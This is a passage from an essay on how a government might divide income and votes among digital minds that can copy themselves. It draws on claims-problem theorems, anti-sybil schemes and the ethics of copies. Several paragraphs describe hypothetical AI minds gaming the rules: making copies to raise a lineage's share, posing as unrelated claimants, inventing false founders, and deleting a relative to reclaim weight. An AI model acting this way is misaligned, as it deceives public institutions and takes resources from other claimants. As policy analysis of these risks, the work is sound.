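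An instance's weight halves every time it makes a copy, and the new copy starts with the same reduced weight. If an instance's history includes *d* copyings, counting its ancestors' copyings up to and including the one that created it, it has 1/2<sup>*d*</sup> of the founder's original weight. If the founder makes all ninety copies one after another, the first gets 5 units, the second 2.5 and the tenth about 0.01, and the founder ends up with far less than a trillionth of a unit. Shares are more even when the copying is spread among the instances. After six rounds in which every instance copies itself, there are 64 instances with about 0.16 units each. If 27 of them copy themselves once more, the clan has 91 members, of whom 37 have about 0.16 units and 54 have about 0.08.

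Whoever controls the copying can exploit this rule. An operator who disliked one instance could use it as the template for every later copy, reducing that instance's income and vote to almost nothing.

Strict per stirpes division can also give human cousins unequal shares, since a grandchild with several siblings gets less than one with none. But a human family tree takes decades to grow, and the people in it differ from one another. Giving A twice as much as C is much harder to defend when they differ only in their logged copying history.

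Dividing the lineage's share equally is the obvious remedy, but it applies a per-head rule within the lineage, so a member can raise its own side's income by making copies. When B makes a copy, C, A's share falls from a half to a third, while B and C together get two thirds, up from B's half. In the clan of 91, a member who made ninety more copies would raise its side's income from about 0.11 units to about 5 and halve the income of each of its ninety relatives. Relatives who all wanted the same things might not mind, but those whose goals had diverged would have good reason to object.

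No rule that pays out a fixed total can both protect A's share from B's copying and give A, B and C equal shares. If A keeps a half after B makes a copy, C, then B and C can have only a quarter each, while equal shares would reduce A's to a third. Members of a lineage could agree in advance on how to divide its income, but the government would still need a default for lineages that could not agree.

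Adding a minimum share to divided weight would at least stop shares from shrinking indefinitely. If an instance could copy itself only when both halves would be worth at least 0.05 units, a lineage with 10 units could reach 128 instances. Each would then have about 0.08 units, too little to split again. A lineage free to set its own shares could reach 200 instances by giving each exactly 0.05 units.

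A divided-weight rule must also specify where an instance's weight goes when the instance shuts down. If the weight went to its nearest relative, A could recover its full share by deleting B. Osage heirs had the same kind of motive in the 1920s. If the weight disappeared, every other lineage would gain a little from each shutdown. Spreading the weight across the surviving members of the lineage would weaken both motives.

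### Merging and splitting claims

Economists have worked out when people can gain by dividing one claim into several. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill 1980; journal article 1982) is about how to divide an estate that is too small to pay everyone with a claim on it. The usual example is a bankrupt firm.

In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (2005, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007), Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai describe a firm that has 6 units of money left and owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3. One way to divide the money is to pay each creditor the same amount, but no more than they are owed. The creditors then get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. But if the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. The first two creditors now have 4 units between them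 instead of 3.5, and can share the gain.

A creditor can also gain by splitting its claim. If the second creditor divides its claim of 3 equally among itself and two invented creditors, the three together collect 3 units instead of 2.5. Under the proportional rule, which pays every creditor the same fraction of what they are owed, it would get about 2.57 units whether it split its claim or not.

O'Neill proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which nobody can change a group's total by merging or splitting claims, provided that the rule also meets four conditions:

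- it pays out the whole estate;
- it treats claimants alike whatever their names;
- small changes in claims don't cause sudden jumps in payments;
- adding someone with a claim of zero doesn't affect anyone else's payment.

Ju and colleagues reach the same result with weaker conditions. There must be at least three potential claimants and only one type of claim, and the rule must cover every way of dividing the same total claim among any group of them. The rule then needs only to pay out the whole amount, prevent gains and losses when two claims merge or one splits in two, and keep payments within an upper or lower limit. Any rule that never makes a negative payment meets the last condition.

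All these results assume that merging and splitting leave the total claim unchanged. The creditor who was owed 3 units is still owed 3 in total after inventing two others. But copying a mind increases the total if each copy gets a full claim of its own. The copying founder turns a claim of 1 into 91 claims of 1, and the proportional rule gives its clan 91 of the 100 units. The rule offers no protection here because, with equal claims, it is the same as the per-head rule.

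The law would therefore have to ensure that copying creates no new claims. If a copy can obtain a claim only from the instance that made it, and payments are proportional to claims, then neither copying nor merging changes what any group receives. This is the best argument for divided weight, because under the theorem's conditions, when claims are conserved, only proportional payment has this property. The law could let the copier give up more or less than half its claim, since the theorem doesn't require an equal split. But the theorem does rule out recalculating equal shares across a lineage whenever somebody copies, because that transfers claims from relatives who had no part in the copying.

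Ju and colleagues also prove that any rule immune to merging and splitting gives nothing to someone whose claim is zero. A publicly funded minimum for every instance cannot meet this condition. Suppose an instance entitled to 0.05 units copies itself, leaving each of the two entitled to 0.025. If the government brings both up to 0.05, the pair receives twice what the single instance did. Taking the minimum from the lineage's own share protects other lineages but leaves less for the copier's relatives.

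Equal division is safe when the set of claimants is fixed. Nobody can then gain by transferring claims, because everyone gets the same share whatever the size of their claim. It becomes vulnerable once claimants can create more claimants. That may be why "one person, one vote" works tolerably well for humans, who cannot produce new adult voters at will.

A government worried only about copying might prefer a rule that penalizes splitting a claim. One such rule makes every claimant lose the same amount, except that no payment can fall below zero. Suppose the ten founders each claim 12 units from the budget of 100, so that each loses 2 and receives 10. If one of them splits its claim in two, each of the eleven claimants loses about 1.8, and the splitter's total falls to about 8.4. This removes the incentive for copies to pose as independent claimants, but two unrelated founders could pose as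 kin, merge their claims, and collect about 21.8 units together instead of 20.

Digital minds might also be able to merge into one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, discusses imaginary AI persons he calls "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge at will. A rule for sharing resources among such minds would have to favor neither dividing nor merging, since they could take whichever form got them more on the day they were counted.

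### Catching false lineages

Neutrality between copying and merging helps little if a clan can invent a founder to claim another share. Human institutions face a simpler version of this problem when one person signs up under several names. Ford (2020) warns in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that people could use fake online identities to cast many votes or collect many shares of a basic income.

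Ford's solution is the "pseudonym party", a regular gathering at which everyone present gets one anonymous digital token. At a set time the organizers close the entrances, then scan one code for each person who leaves and publish the list of tokens. Anyone who was there can check that the list has no more tokens than the number of people they saw. The tokens expire at the next gathering, and large groups would need to hold their gatherings at the same time. Nobody has to give a name, because the method relies only on each person having one body that can be in one place at a time.

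Software has no such body, and a founder could rent ninety robots as easily as one. Ford designed the system to exclude software. A state could use it to protect an income reserved for humans, because a founder could not pass its copies off as people. But the state could not use it to tell whether two digital minds came from the same original.

To find that out, officials would need records of copying, or would have to compare the minds' stored data. A new copy would match its original almost perfectly, but a copy would be harder to recognize if it had learned new things for years or if its founder had deliberately altered it. Officials might also wrongly suspect two honest minds of being copies because they were built on the same base model.

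Strict checks would burden honest newcomers as well as cheats. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies this trade-off for creditors who can exaggerate what they are owed. In its model, supporting a true claim costs money, and supporting a false one costs at least as much per unit. Creditors tell the truth if proving a true unit costs no more than the least it could add to their payment, and supporting a false unit costs at least the most it could add. Under the proportional rule, honest proof must therefore be free, and a false claim must cost at least its face value.

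They find that a different rule allows the widest range of costs. With *N* claimants, it keeps everyone honest if proving a true claim costs no more than 1/*N* of its value and supporting a false one costs at least 1 − 1/*N*. For ten claimants, these limits are 10% and 90%. But because the rule isn't proportional, it can reward claimants for merging or splitting, depending on how much money there is relative to the claims. So the rule that best resists exaggeration is not the one that best resists invented claimants.

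The model covers exaggerated amounts, so it doesn't apply directly to invented lineages, but the ten founders face a similar trade-off. An honest newcomer gains about 9.1 units by registering as an eleventh lineage, and a clan gains about 8.2 by registering a second time. A fee that everyone had to pay would deter the clan only if it exceeded 8.2 units, which would leave the newcomer with 0.9 at most. Fining only the cheats would be fairer. If officials detected one false lineage in ten and took back its gain, the fine would have to exceed about 74 units to deter the clan. That is more than seven times the clan's honest income, and the fine would do little to deter a clan that could not pay it.

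### Equal minds and unequal shares

Even a lineage rule that nobody could cheat would give some minds much less than others exactly like them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind works much like an ordinary adult human's. She is subject to laws and economic arrangements like everyone else, but cannot vote, own property or choose to enter a contract. The paper argues that she has much the same interest in political participation as a human does. A copy of Emma would have that interest from its first moment. If it had only 1/91 of a vote because it belonged to a clan of 91, it could fairly ask why having relatives should reduce its say over laws that bind it as fully as they bind a founder.

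Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans able to duplicate themselves would probably accept similar limits. This is a good answer to the charge of discriminating against machines, but a less convincing answer to the copy, because they imagine voters accepting the limit before any duplicates exist. Suppose instead that someone had to choose a rule without knowing which of the hundred minds they would be. The per-head rule would give them 1 unit for certain. A lineage share would give them a 9% chance of 10 units and a 91% chance of about 0.11. The average is the same, so anyone who dislikes risk would choose equal shares per head.

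Before the copying starts, a lineage share removes the financial reason to make the ninety copies. If nobody makes them, there are ten minds with 10 units each. The main argument for a lineage share is therefore that it prevents copying. That argument is weaker once a large clan exists, and it does little to justify leaving the clan's members without enough to run on.

Equal status may not require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post written for Arb Research, points out that many governments pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair. If a human needs more money to survive than a digital mind does, a government could pay humans more. The same argument supports paying each copy at least what it needs to keep running, even when the rest of the income goes to lineages.

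Differences in need do not help justify unequal votes, because a mind that costs little to run has as much at stake in an election or a criminal law as one that costs a lot. Diluting a copy's vote therefore needs a stronger justification than diluting its income. The risk that someone could make enough copies of a mind to form a majority may provide one.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a reason to treat very short-lived copies differently. They follow Rawls in viewing a person as someone who exercises a sense of justice and a conception of the good over a complete life. An instance that runs for a few minutes could perhaps feel pain, but they think it is much less clear that it could be a person. That would support a waiting period before copies could vote, but it would not justify denying them basic protection in the meantime, because a copy that can suffer can do so immediately.

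### Copies nobody agreed to

Divided weight seems fairest when a founder chooses to copy itself and accepts the reduced weight. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could copy a digital mind against its will inside a private computer, where nobody else would see it. They compare this kind of software piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking.

If the law took a copy's share of income and voting power from the mind it was copied from, a thief who stole A's stored file and started one copy would cut A's income and vote in half. Ninety-nine stolen copies sharing equally with A would leave A with a hundredth of each. This would be an easy way to ruin a rival. Copying alone would not change an election, since unaltered copies would probably vote as A does, but a thief who edited the copies' opinions could turn most of A's vote against A's side.

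The weight should therefore come from whoever made the copy. Bostrom and Shulman hold that both an AI's developer and anyone who starts a particular instance of it have a duty to consider its welfare, which fits with making them pay. A bond suits a company, which can post one even though it has no vote to share. The copy's own vote is harder to settle. Denying it a vote because its maker had none to give would penalize it for somebody else's act, but giving it a full vote could let a company manufacture voters. Giving such copies a vote only after they had lived independently of their maker for some years might be a tolerable compromise, though a company willing to wait could still raise loyal voters.

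The original's consent doesn't fully settle the matter either. A copy will usually remember agreeing to the terms, because it shares its original's past up to the moment of copying, so it is more closely connected to the decision than any human child is to its parents' choices. But the mind that agreed did not know whether it would continue as the first copy, with 5 units, or as the ninetieth, with almost nothing. An operator could also have trained it to agree to anything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. A minimum for copies should therefore depend on what an instance needs, even if its founder was willing to accept less.
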